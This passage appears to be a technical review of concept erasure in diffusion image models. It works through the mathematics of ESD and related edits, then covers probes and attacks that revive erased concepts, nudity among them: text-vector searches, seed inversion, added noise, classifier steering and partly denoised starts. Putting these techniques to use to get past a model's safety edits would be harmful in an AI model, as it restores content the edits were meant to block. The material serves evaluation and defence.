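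p(wolf | "a dog") · p("a dog") / p(wolf) = 1 × 0.005 / 0.001 = 5

No probability can be 5, so no joint distribution of these captions and pictures contains both predictions.

This inconsistency is harmless when the prompt is "a dog". The edited model makes the prediction the original made for "a wolf", so the sampler takes the same steps as it would have for "a wolf", at any guidance scale. The inconsistency matters for other uses of the prediction, such as negative prompts, which many programs let users enter to describe what the sampler should steer away from. If a user of the edited model enters "a dog" as a negative prompt, the sampler steers away from wolves, and dogs stay as likely as before.

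The unconditional prediction therefore contains pictures that no ordinary prompt selects. The probabilities would add up again if an extra caption that nobody types accounted for the five dogs. An attacker searching for a text vector that revives an erased concept is looking for one that acts as this missing caption.

### The density that ESD's formula names

ESD does not copy the distribution of an existing prompt, so what its edited model should draw is less obvious. Dividing its training goal by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) turns the noise predictions into scores:

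∇ log p_t(x_t) − η ∇ log p_t(c | x_t)

This is the gradient of the logarithm of p_t(x)/p_t(c | x)^η. For finished pictures, the corresponding density is p(x)/p(c | x)^η, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x)^(1+η)/p(x | c)^η. Dividing by p(c | x)^η makes a picture more likely the less it resembles the target, as intended, but this increase has no upper limit.

An example in one dimension shows the consequence. Let a "picture" be a single number, and write N(m) for a bell curve with variance 1 centred at m. The original model draws half its pictures from N(2), which is the target, and half from N(−2), which is everything else. With η = 1 the new density is proportional to p(x)²/N(2), and expanding the square gives

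N(−2)²/N(2) + 2·N(−2) + N(2)

The exponent in the first term is −(x + 2)² + (x − 2)²/2, which equals −(x + 6)²/2 + 16. So the density is proportional to

e¹⁶·N(−6) + 2·N(−2) + N(2)

Since e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million, only about one sample in three million would come from the two original positions combined. The edit has therefore removed the pictures it was supposed to preserve along with the target. Nearly all the other samples would lie around −6, although the original model drew a number below −6 only about once in 63,000 tries.

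With η = 1, the main cluster moves from −2 to −6 because dividing by p(c | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) raises the density more at lower x. The division multiplies the density by about 3,000 at −2 and by about 26 billion at −6, while the original density falls by a factor of only 3,000 between those points. For other values of η, the main cluster lies at −2 − 4η. The usual guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies η by 7.5, so an ESD model with η = 1 has its nominal cluster at −32.

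### The sampler does not follow the formula

A sampler would draw from this density if the prediction at every noise level were the score of this density with that much noise added. ESD instead applies its formula at each noise level to densities that already contain the noise. This generally gives a different result from applying the formula first and then adding noise.

At ᾱ = 0.1 the two original clusters have moved to 0.63 and −0.63, still with variance 1. ESD's formula then gives

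e^1.6·N(−1.90) + 2·N(−0.63) + N(0.63)

The far component has a weight of about 5, or 62% of the total. Adding the same noise to the final density would put the three clusters in the same places, but the far one would keep its weight of e¹⁶, because noise moves samples without changing how many belong to each cluster.

The deterministic sampler is simple enough to solve in this example. Let m = 2√ᾱ, which rises from 0 to 2 as the noise disappears. With exact scores, a sample moves according to

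dx/dm = 2 tanh(mx) − 1

from a starting point drawn from N(0). Solving this numerically shows that starting points above about 0.9 end up on the target's side, and these make up roughly 19% of the total. Most of the others finish between −3 and −7. So a model that should draw the target about once in nine million pictures draws it almost once in five. At a guidance scale of 7.5 almost no samples reach the target, but most land around −30, where the original model draws nothing.

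Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove the same kind of mismatch for ordinary guidance towards a prompt. In one of their examples, the unconditional distribution is a bell curve with variance 2, and the prompt selects one with the same centre and variance 1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the nominal density has a variance of 0.235. Their exact solutions give 0.011 for the deterministic sampler and 0.143 for the one that adds fresh noise, although the two samplers agree without guidance. In a two-cluster example similar to the one above, both samplers overshoot the cluster the prompt selects, and the deterministic one produces a lopsided distribution.

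Setting the guidance scale in the variance example to −1 corresponds to ESD with η = 1. The nominal density is then constant over an infinite line, so it cannot integrate to 1 and does not define a probability distribution. The samplers still produce a distribution, with a variance of 4 or 4.67 depending on the sampler.

Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, the noisy sampler with guidance is equivalent to alternating between two moves at each noise level. The first removes a little noise using the model's unguided prediction for the prompt. The second takes one step of a random walk that favours regions where the guided density for that level is high. Enough steps of the walk would produce samples from the guided density, but the sampler takes only one before moving to the next noise level.

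Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, reached a similar diagnosis for combinations of several diffusion models. They concluded that the sampler, not the model, caused the failures, and they improved results with Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers, which take more steps at each noise level. In the one-dimensional ESD example, a more faithful sampler would eliminate the target but also send everything else to −6.

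It is unclear how far these examples carry over to real pictures. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes a result by Pavasovic and colleagues that guided sampling recovers the correct conditional distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, with corrections to the mean and variance in finite dimensions. That result concerns guidance towards a prompt, and guidance away from one could behave differently. ESD's pictures are usually coherent, so a real edited network evidently doesn't fail as badly as the example suggests. ESD's training is approximate and covers only noisy images that the model produces for the target's prompt.

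### Making the push depend on the picture

Negative prompting uses the same formula as ESD but applies it while sampling, without changing the weights. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, show that it fails completely on one-dimensional mixtures, and trace the failure to the push away from the target being strongest where it isn't needed. In the two-cluster example, once the noise is gone, the push has a strength of 0.0013 at the target, +2, and 4 at the other cluster, −2.

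One alternative replaces 1/p(c | x)^η with 1 − p(c | x), the probability that the picture does not show the unwanted concept. This factor never exceeds 1, so the resulting density always has a finite integral. In the two-cluster example, p(x)(1 − p(c | x)) is exactly half of N(−2), which is the cut-out distribution before rescaling. The formula also holds at every noise level, because adding noise to a sum or difference of densities gives the same result as adding it to each and then combining them, which isn't true of powers and ratios.

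In terms of predictions, the change replaces the constant η with

p_t(c | x) / (1 − p_t(c | x))

which is close to zero when the picture shows no sign of the concept and grows as the concept appears. The difficulty is that the sampler needs the value of p_t(c | x), whereas guidance supplies only its gradient. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it as sampling proceeds. After each step, they compare how well the conditional and unconditional predictions anticipated the new noisy image, and raise or lower the probability accordingly.

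They tested the method on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, removing one class at a time. Ideally, the edited model would produce none of the removed class and equal shares of the other nine. On all four classes they report, the method came closer to this ideal than negative prompting did when both let through very few images of the removed class. In a small test with Stable Diffusion, they asked for an English breakfast while steering away from "view of skyline". Negative prompting altered the breakfast, for example by changing a teacup, while their method left it almost unchanged.

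The Stable Diffusion test covered only five prompts, with settings chosen by hand for each, and did not measure how reliably the unwanted object disappeared. Koulischer and colleagues warn that a failure this clear in one dimension may be less severe in many dimensions. In principle, replacing η in ESD's training objective with their factor should make a prompt for the target sample from everything except the target, but the empty prompt would still produce the target as often as before.

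### After the diffusion loss has risen

Unlike ESD's formula, gradient ascent does not specify a density, and the edited network's output need not be the score of any density, even at a single noise level.

A score is the gradient of a log density, so a path that follows it always climbs and can never return to its starting point. The prediction that minimizes the diffusion loss satisfies this constraint automatically, but a network pushed away from that prediction may not.

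A model's diffusion loss can rise without any change in the distribution it samples from. For example, if each picture is a pair of numbers and the pictures form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the origin, the correct noise prediction always points straight out from the centre. Adding a slight anticlockwise component to each prediction raises the loss, because every prediction is now wrong. The new predictions don't match the gradient of any density, because no density has a gradient that circles the origin. The deterministic sampler then rotates each point around the centre as it removes the noise. Rotating a round cloud leaves it unchanged, so with small enough steps the model samples from exactly the same distribution as before. The objective of gradient ascent doesn't rule out such changes, but in practice ascent usually does change the pictures, often by wrecking them.

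A network can also fail across noise levels. Even if its prediction at each level is the gradient of some density, those densities may not be progressively noisier versions of the same distribution, which is what went wrong with ESD's formula. Du and colleagues propose a network that outputs a single number, an energy, for each noisy image and uses the gradient of that number as the prediction. This design guarantees that the prediction at each level is a gradient, and a sampler can use the energy to compare the probabilities of two images and reject a bad step. It does not by itself make the noise levels consistent.

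Likelihoods are hard to measure after an edit partly because the network's predictions may no longer be true scores. A picture's likelihood can be calculated in several ways. One uses the network's denoising errors at all noise levels. Another runs the deterministic sampler backwards from the picture to noise and tracks how much it stretches or compresses the space around the picture. These methods agree when the predictions are true scores, as in a well-trained model. After gradient ascent they can differ, and the deterministic and noisy samplers can draw from different distributions, so a likelihood applies to a particular combination of network and method.

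Counting pictures avoids the problem but needs large samples. If 3,000 pictures drawn from an empty prompt contain no dog, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Alberti and colleagues found no T-shirt in 30,720 samples, which puts the T-shirt rate below about one in 10,000. The likelihood of one dog picture is also little evidence about P(S_C), the total probability of all dog pictures.

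### Choosing the distribution in advance

Some recent work specifies the edited model's distribution before designing the training, reversing the usual order. In *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) look for a distribution p that is as close as possible to the original q while meeting a requirement about the concept's distribution q_u. They consider three requirements, each with an exact solution, and the table applies these solutions to the two-cluster example.

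| Requirement | Best distribution is proportional to | Two-cluster example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from p to q_u is at least b | q^(1+η) / q_u^η | With η = 1, nearly everything moves to −6 |
| KL divergence from q_u to p is at least b | q − λ q_u | The target shrinks and vanishes as λ approaches ½ |
| Average of q_u(x) over the model's pictures is at most a limit | q · exp(−λ q_u) | The target thins out and the other cluster stays put |

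The top row is ESD's density, so ESD's formula is correct for its requirement, but the requirement is questionable. A model that draws only from N(−2) has already lost the target completely, and its KL divergence to the target is 8. The divergence is 32 for a model that draws from N(−6). A strict enough threshold on this divergence therefore forces the remaining pictures to move even after the target has gone. Khalafi and colleagues saw this in a mixture of three clusters, where ESD's type of target density pushed the two retained clusters away and the limit on average likelihood did not.

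Descending on the loss for all pictures, with distribution q, while ascending with weight λ on the loss for the unwanted ones, with distribution q_u, corresponds to the target q − λ q_u. With λ = k/n, this is the ideal target for deleting k of n training pictures. It is a density only while it stays non-negative. Strengthening the ascent term, as Alberti and colleagues did to speed up forgetting, leaves the loss without a minimum because the target would need a negative probability.

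In practice, the framework lets the user set the strength of an edit by stating a threshold. Most methods add a forgetting term and a retention term with fixed weights, but here training raises the weight on any requirement the model hasn't yet met and lowers it on the others. Khalafi and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist even though the set of allowed distributions isn't convex. The proof combines parts of two distributions to show that any compromise between their results is also achievable.

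One study deleted three celebrity faces from a face generator and compared its method with one that weights all three equally. At the same degree of forgetting, the study's method changed the generator's other output less because it gave the most weight to the faces that were hardest to forget. The study also removed horses from pictures of cowboys in a small, distilled version of Stable Diffusion. At equal levels of forgetting, limiting average likelihood kept the cowboys closer to the original than ESD's type of target did. Training sometimes diverged, though, and the published comparison includes only runs that converged.

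That likelihood also differs slightly from the one in the table. For a given picture, Khalafi and colleagues can estimate only the ratio of its likelihood with the prompt "horse" to its likelihood with an empty prompt. By Bayes' rule this ratio is proportional to p(c | x), so the program in effect limits how strongly the model's own implicit classifier detects horses. They compute the ratio with the original model, whose predictions are still approximately scores. The edit trains small add-on matrices in the cross-attention layers, which ESD-x also edits. It specifies the distribution only for the prompt "cowboy", so it does not determine how often the model draws horses from an empty prompt.

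The exact solutions also assume that a network can represent any distribution. Khalafi and colleagues expect a large gap between the ideal and the trained model when the concept is entangled with things worth keeping, or when the edit trains only small add-on matrices, both of which are common in concept erasure.

Kim and colleagues included the version for deleting individual pictures in their tests of repeated deletion. After 50 deletions, 0.7% of the initially forgotten faces had returned, fewer than with SISS. After 300, 19.1% had returned, more than twice the share with SISS, and the pictures were also worse, with an FID of 33.4 compared with 21.8 for SISS. An exact target for each deletion evidently doesn't keep the model close to the intended distribution over hundreds of deletions.

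Ahn and colleagues soften the cut-out distribution. Its 0-or-1 factor gives a sampler no direction to follow, so they replace it with exp(−λE), where E is an energy that is high for pictures of the concept. For E, they use the CLIP similarity between the picture and the concept's name. This similarity has a fixed range, so the new factor is bounded, unlike 1/p(c | x)^η.

EGLOCE does not change the model's weights. During part of sampling, it estimates the clean picture at each step, decodes that estimate and moves the noisy image three times in the direction that lowers the energy. A second energy keeps the picture similar to the user's prompt. These moves approximate the softened density, but the finished pictures are not guaranteed to follow it. Users can also skip the procedure, as they can a filter.

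Ahn and colleagues added EGLOCE to four existing methods and tested it on nudity. With RECE, the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 14.1% to 9.2%, and the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack fell from 12.7% to 2.5%. The gains were smaller with ESD. Its I2P share fell from 23.4% to 20.9%, and two other attacks became slightly more successful. With all four methods, images generated from ordinary captions matched those captions slightly better than before.

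The procedure achieved little on painting styles. After ESD erased Van Gogh's style, an automatic judge still recognised it in 20% of pictures, and adding EGLOCE raised that to 25%. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which captures a picture's content much better than its brushwork. They also found that the sampler can lower the energy through small changes to the image that a person would not notice. A density defined by a classifier's score excludes only pictures in which the classifier recognises the concept.

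## Testing whether the concept is still in the model

The direct way to tell avoidance from removal is to estimate P(S_C) by generating pictures from an empty prompt and counting those that show the target, but for a rare object this takes thousands of pictures per edit. Lu and colleagues used a less direct method that takes less computation. They help the edited model produce the target by some means other than a cleverer prompt, then check how often the target appears. Each kind of help is a probe, and its results should differ depending on whether the edit causes avoidance or removal.

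The study used seven methods to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, STEREO, Task Vectors and gradient ascent. The targets were ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The study used more than 100,000 pictures. For objects, one score is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier's top guess is the target. For both objects and styles, a CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the target's name.

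The classifier recognizes the target in about 78% of the unedited model's pictures, which is in effect the ceiling. After an edit by any of the seven methods, the target's own prompt produced it in at most 4.4% of pictures, so all seven pass the ordinary test.

The CLIP scores are harder to interpret. They run from about 20 for a picture without the target to 30 for a good picture of it, and within one method they typically vary by 2 to 5 points. Pictures that only resemble the target also get intermediate scores. On the target's own prompt, gradient ascent had a higher CLIP score than UCE (24.3 against 22.4), although the classifier found the target less often after gradient ascent (0.6% against 4.4%).

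### What each probe varies

Lu and colleagues test the edited model with visual context. They cut a square out of the middle of a picture of the erased concept, such as a church, and have the model fill it in. A model that only avoids the concept should complete the church, since the walls around the gap still make one likely, while a model that no longer has the concept should put something else there.

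In another probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the edited model finishes the image. After five steps the image is still mostly noise, but its rough layout has begun to settle. If the edit works by avoidance, the edited model should often continue to the target, whereas after removal it should drift to something else. In the one-dimensional ESD example, samples that started far enough to one side ended on the target despite the edit, and the original model's early steps put the sample on that side.

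For UCE, this mostly tests the unconditional prediction. Lu and colleagues used the empty prompt as UCE's substitute for the target, so the conditional prediction for the target's name should nearly equal the unconditional one. The difference that guidance amplifies is then close to zero, and the rest of the picture depends almost entirely on the unconditional prediction. The test is harder with ESD, because its reversed guidance pushes away from the target at every remaining step.

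The noise probe adds extra random noise at each sampling step. A deterministic sampler follows a single path from each starting noise, and an edit may only steer those paths around the target. The added noise pushes the image off its path. If pictures of the target are still probable under the model, some images should end up close enough to one for the model to finish it. This should rarely happen if the concept has been removed.

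Lu and colleagues back this with a proof sketch. They assume that the edited network still gives a weak signal of the concept for some noisy images. A theorem about random processes then implies that a sampler with added noise can come close to one of those images, from which it has some chance of generating the target. They conclude that the probability of drawing the target is above zero. This is a very weak result, because Gaussian noise gives almost any picture a probability above zero. It would hold for dogs even in a model retrained without pictures of dogs, so only the measured rates are informative.

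The classifier probe, which Lu and colleagues added for the NeurIPS version, steers image generation with a classifier instead of the prompt. If the edit only stopped the prompt from steering the model toward the target concept, the classifier should bring the concept back. If the edit made images of the concept improbable, steering with the classifier should mostly produce images of something else or spoil the image.

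Earlier work usually tested for an erased concept by optimising text inputs to bring it back. This test recovered the target in 58% to 71% of pictures from UCE, ESD-x and RECE, 32% from ESD-u, and about 6% or fewer from Task Vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the target. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on pictures of the other concepts, which the edit should have left unchanged. The rows run from least to most damage to those other concepts.

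| Method | Own prompt | Text search | Masked picture | Begun for 5 steps | Begun for 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
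| Task Vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The classifier probe is missing from the table because its scores come from a third-party summary of the NeurIPS version, which omits ESD-u. The summary's other figures match the preprint's. According to the summary, Lu and colleagues recovered the target in 47.8% of images from ESD-x, 45.6% from UCE, 33.3% from RECE, 30.2% from Task Vectors, 5.8% from STEREO and 3.7% from gradient ascent. Combining the classifier with extra noise raised the recovery rate to 75.6% for UCE and 73.3% for ESD-x, almost the unedited model's rate.

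### How well the two groups hold up

The methods split most clearly into two groups when they have to finish a picture that has already been through five denoising steps. UCE, ESD-x, RECE and ESD-u score between 32% and 43%, and the other three score between 1% and 3%. Lu and colleagues concluded in the preprint that erasure methods "may operate" in two distinct ways, and in the final version that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

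The more steps the original model runs, the weaker the result is as evidence about the edited one. If the original ran all 50 steps, every method would score 78%. With a ten-step start, the original model contributes more to the picture, and the scores are higher for every method. Gradient ascent still reaches only 3.2%, so a ten-step start doesn't produce the target by itself, at least in a model as badly damaged as that one.

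All seven methods score similarly on the masked pictures, between 61.7% and 69.1%, against 77.7% for the unedited model. The classifier scores the whole image and the hole covers only about a fifth of it, so a church can still be recognised from the rest of the picture. The published tables don't include the classifier's score with the hole left blank, which would be a natural comparison.

CLIP scores taken only inside the hole are more informative, and they don't divide the methods in the same way. The unedited model scores 29.5 there, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, RECE 26.3, Task Vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u, which behaves like the avoidance methods on most probes, filled the hole with less of the target than gradient ascent did. ESD-u trains the layers that process the picture whatever the prompt, so some loss of this kind would be unsurprising. However,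 the differences are smaller than the variation between pictures.

The results for Task Vectors are the hardest to interpret. It resisted the text searches and scored 2.4% on pictures begun for five steps, yet it filled a hole in *Starry Night* with recognisable Van Gogh, and the classifier's steering recovered its targets nearly as often as RECE's. This could be avoidance, but it could also be partial removal, because a strong enough push can revive something that has become rare, as in the dogs and wolves example. A classifier's push can be stronger than the prompt's, and Lu and colleagues tried a range of strengths. The strength needed to bring back each target would be a better measure of how far it had been removed than the highest score at any strength.

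STEREO shows a different weakness. Some of the target survives in the model, but single mild interventions rarely recover it. With a five-step start its score was 3.2%, but with a ten-step start it was 21.2%, a much steeper rise than for Task Vectors or gradient ascent. Steering and extra noise, which got 5.8% and 1.1% separately, together recovered the target in 20.3% of its pictures.

A text attack that searches for whole prompts recovered 7.2% against RECE. The rate was 36.5% when the model continued pictures already begun for five steps, and 45.4% for those begun for ten. These higher rates are surprising only next to the 7.2%, because one would expect them from a method that edits only cross-attention, however many inputs it redirects.

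The noise scores are hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues keep only the picture CLIP judges best from about two dozen attempts per prompt. If a model draws the target in 4.4% of single attempts, as UCE does, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 24 shows it is 1 − 0.956²⁴, or 66%. UCE scores only 21.9%, so either its erasure failures cluster on a few prompts or concepts, or CLIP often picks the wrong picture. In either case, the score doesn't show that noise made the target more likely in any one picture.

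A comparison of samplers in the appendix is better evidence. With an ordinary random sampler and no extra noise, the classifier recognised the target in 20.4% of ESD-x's pictures, 16.9% of UCE's and 13.0% of ESD-u's, compared with 3.6%, 4.4% and 1.0% with the deterministic sampler. Lu and colleagues don't state whether the figures for the random sampler also involve picking the best of several pictures. If those figures don't, a good part of these methods' apparent erasure depends on which standard sampler the user chooses.

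### Damage that looks like removal

The three methods that resist the probes best also do the most harm to other concepts. Ranking the seven methods by their accuracy on other concepts gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they finish the target after five steps, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a consequence of removal, since lowering the likelihood of one region distorts the regions around it. But a model that had become worse at drawing in general would also score low on every probe.

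Gradient ascent needs checking because it lowers accuracy on other concepts from about 78% to 52.2%, even though Lu and colleagues trained cautiously and stopped much earlier for two of the targets. If the edit had damaged everything evenly, the targets would also appear in about 52% of pictures. They appeared in 0.6%, so most of the loss on the targets is specific to them.

That argument works for ordinary prompts. It is weaker for the probes, because a damaged network might be especially bad at finishing a picture that another model began, or at responding to a classifier's push. One control would be to have the model from which churches were erased finish a half-made picture of a golf ball. If it finishes golf balls about as often as it draws them from a prompt, general damage is unlikely to explain its failure on churches. Lu and colleagues report scores for other concepts only with ordinary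 prompts.

A search can also fail because the model is damaged. Text searches follow the network's own gradients, which may not lead anywhere useful if training has pushed the network far from a good prediction. After erasure by gradient ascent, the search's pictures matched the target's name less well than pictures from the plain prompt, with CLIP scores of 22.7 and 24.3. Gradient ascent's 0.6% under text search may therefore partly reflect a failed search.

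A classifier may also stop recognising an object because the whole picture is badly degraded. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, used ESD to erase parachutes from SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates pictures in one to four steps. Their classifier detected no parachute in 82.8% of the four-step pictures, but they found that the pictures were dense, abstract and cartoonish. For other edits, they report that pictures with similar classifier scores showed visibly different amounts of the concept.

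### Probes that may supply the concept themselves

A probe can also make an erased concept look as if it is still in the model. The text search that recovered 71.2% of UCE's targets learns a new text vector from pictures of the target. Researchers invented this technique, textual inversion, to get a model to draw a particular object it had no word for, such as someone's own toy. A vector learned from pictures of churches can therefore carry information about churches into the model. According to the same summary of the NeurIPS version, Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also that the steering classifier may introduce its own biases.

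The same searches and the same kind of classifier recovered very little from the gradient ascent model, which is some reassurance that they can't produce a target from just any network. But that model is damaged, so it is a poor substitute for an undamaged model that has never seen the target.

Tests on image classifiers show how much a proper baseline can matter. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods that make a classifier forget one class. Four of them brought accuracy on the forgotten class down to 0.02% or less. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features, still identified the class in 70% to 83% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the original network. The same probe scored 45.1% on a network retrained without the class, because features learned from other classes are enough to pick out many of its pictures. Comparing the probe's scores with zero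 would therefore overstate how much of the class remained. The evidence of incomplete forgetting is the gap of 25 to 38 points above the retrained network, which is still substantial.

Retraining Stable Diffusion as a baseline takes too much compute, but retraining a small generator would be feasible. With a model of handwritten digits, for example, one could run every probe on both the edited network and a network trained without the target, and count only the difference between their results.

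A baseline matters even more when the test changes the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that prompt-based tests don't show how easily a concept can be restored in the weights, and proposes two probes that do. One restores gradients that the edit suppressed, and the other teaches the model the concept again from a few example pictures. An edit that a few examples can reverse is fragile, which matters to anyone who releases a model's weights. But an ordinary model can also learn a new object from a few examples, so quick recovery doesn't show that the concept was still present unless the edited model relearns it faster than a comparable model learns something new.

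### Seeds that reproduce erased pictures

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (CVPR 2025), Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues varied the starting noise, or seed, and kept the target's own text. The deterministic sampler turns a seed into a picture, and running it backwards gives an approximate way to find a seed for a given picture. They did this on edited models with existing pictures of the erased concept. They reasoned that if the edit worked, no seed should be both likely and able to reproduce such a picture well. They tested nine methods, including ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation and EraseDiff, on six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a kind of fish). They did not test every method on every concept.

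Every method failed the test. The recovered seeds reproduced the pictures with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels or more, meaning a typical pixel error of at most 6% of the brightness range. The match was somewhat worse for finely textured pictures, such as Van Gogh's paintings and pictures of churches, than for smooth ones.

To judge whether a seed is likely, they use its negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian from which the sampler draws seeds. For a seed z with d numbers, this is

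(d/2) ln 2π + ½‖z‖²

Stable Diffusion's seeds have 16,384 numbers, so a random seed scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of only 91. Seeds recovered from real pictures score higher, so Rusanovsky and colleagues use ordinary photographs of other things as a baseline. They measure how far the scores of seeds for pictures of the erased concept lie from those of random seeds, then divide by the same distance for the ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that seeds for the erased concept are no more unusual than those for ordinary photographs. A successful edit should give a large ratio.

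The highest ratio was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes. The paper's example distributions fit a ratio of squared distances, so ESD's parachute seeds were probably about 1.6 times as far from typical noise as the seeds of ordinary photographs. Many ratios were close to the unedited model's, and some were below 1. In the model that EraseDiff edited to remove nudity, seeds for pictures of the erased concept averaged about 24,400 on the paper's distance measure and seeds for ordinary photographs 24,900, so the seeds for the erased concept were the more likely ones.

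"Likely" is relative here. A score of 24,400 is more than 12 standard deviations above the average for a random seed, so ordinary sampling would practically never produce a seed with that score. The same is true of the seeds for ordinary photographs. The result therefore shows that the edit didn't make the target's pictures less likely than other pictures, but it doesn't show how often a user would get them by chance.

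A seed's likelihood is also only part of the likelihood of a picture. For an exactly reversible sampler, the two are related by

log p(x) = log N(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

where N is the Gaussian density of the seed z. The second term measures how large a region of seeds leads to pictures close to x. An edit could shrink that region drastically without moving it to an unlikely place, and the ratio would hardly change. This is the sense in which a picture can have a perfectly good seed and still be very improbable.

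A second experiment only partly addresses this. Starting from unrelated photographs, Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten well-separated seeds for each picture they tried. In one case the new seeds were at a distance of about 152 from the original, compared with about 181 between two independent random seeds. They suggest that completely erasing a concept may be intractable because there are so many seeds to deal with. Some of these seeds probably exist because the image decoder, which these edits don't change, can turn many different latents into nearly the same picture. Finding many seeds also gives little information about the size of the region they come from.

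They also tested how much the backwards run can reproduce regardless of meaning. They cut a picture of a church into small tiles, shuffled them and looked for a seed that would reproduce the shuffled picture in a model from which churches had been erased. The model partly succeeded. After the tiles were put back in place, the reproduced picture's CLIP score for "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, but a classifier's confidence that it showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The model had not learned the scrambled picture, so some of the reproduction in the main experiment must come from a general ability to rebuild any picture.

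Rusanovsky and colleagues answer that the two pictures still score differently on their measures. The shuffled picture's seed was less likely than the intact church's (23,890 against 23,050, where lower is more likely), and its reproduction was much worse, at 15 decibels. The reproduction quality is the stronger evidence, because a seed score of 23,890 is still better than the average for ordinary photographs in the EraseDiff model, although that model was edited differently.

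The study fits the view that redirects leave the target's pictures about where they were. It can't confirm the split that Lu and colleagues propose, because its nine methods don't include gradient ascent, Task Vectors or STEREO. Running the same test on those three would show whether the methods that resist the other probes also push the target's seeds further out.

### Measures inside the network

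Two studies from 2026 compare the network's internal quantities before and after an edit rather than relying on finished images. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the noise prediction for a word at the noisiest step as the word's location in the model. The image contains almost no information at that step, so differences between predictions come mainly from the text. In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" lie close together, while three looser synonyms lie well away from them. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved far from their original locations, but those for the other three words had barely moved.

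Li and colleagues also prove that successful redirection must move the prediction. Let Δ be the squared distance in the original model between the prediction for the target and that for its substitute, and let δ be the remaining squared error after training. If δ is smaller than Δ, the target's prediction has moved by a squared distance of at least

(√Δ − √δ)²

This follows from the triangle inequality, since a prediction that started far from the substitute and ended close to it must have moved most of the way there. The converse is false because a prediction can move far without getting closer to the substitute. The bound also covers only the response to the target's name, so a perfect redirect would satisfy it even if the concept remained in the model.

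Xiahou and colleagues look at features instead of predictions. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable things. Suppressing a single one removed nudity from pictures, whereas no single feature removed churches. Their feature overlap score compares the 20 most active features before and after an edit:

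score = [(1 − r_c) + r_o] / 2

Here r_c is the share of the top features that stay the same for prompts containing the target, and r_o is the corresponding share for other prompts. An ideal edit replaces all the target's features and none of the others, for a score of 1. A companion score uses the correlation between activity patterns instead of the share of unchanged features.

The table gives their averages over four concepts on SDXL-Turbo, beside the average success rate of three sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity. ConceptPrune disables individual neurons linked to the target. ConceptACP, which Xiahou and colleagues propose, trains one layer to suppress the target's features.

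| Method | Feature overlap | Activity correlation | Nudity prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptACP | 0.90 | 0.96 | 8.6% |
| ESD | 0.76 | 0.73 | 27.3% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.8% |
| UCE | 0.57 | 0.53 | 25.5% |

Feature scores and prompt tests rank the methods differently. ConceptPrune has almost the lowest feature scores but resists the prompts best, while ESD does well on features but barely improves on the unedited model's 30.6%. This is partly because of how the feature score combines its two halves. An edit that changes nothing (r_c = r_o = 1) and an edit that replaces every feature in the layer (r_c = r_o = 0) both score 0.5. Xiahou and colleagues read UCE's score as a sign that it did little, and ConceptPrune's as a sign that it disturbed unrelated features. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on the separate shares, not the combined score.

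Part of ConceptACP's lead also comes from its training, which suppresses features from the same kind of autoencoder that does the scoring. Xiahou and colleagues warn that their measures may favour such methods, and describe the measures as diagnostic tools to use alongside tests of the output. ESD's best feature scores, 0.93 and 0.97, came from the parachute edit, which also produced the abstract, cartoonish pictures.

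The score examines cross-attention layers, and its target half uses prompts that contain the target. A redirect that made "church" activate the features of a barn would score very well even if the model still drew churches from an empty prompt. To test for removal, the same comparison would have to use noisy pictures of churches with no prompt and check whether the edited network still responds to them as it did before.

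## What the edited model draws instead

All the probes above test for the target concept. The image the model draws in its place is also evidence, because avoidance and removal should lead to different replacements.

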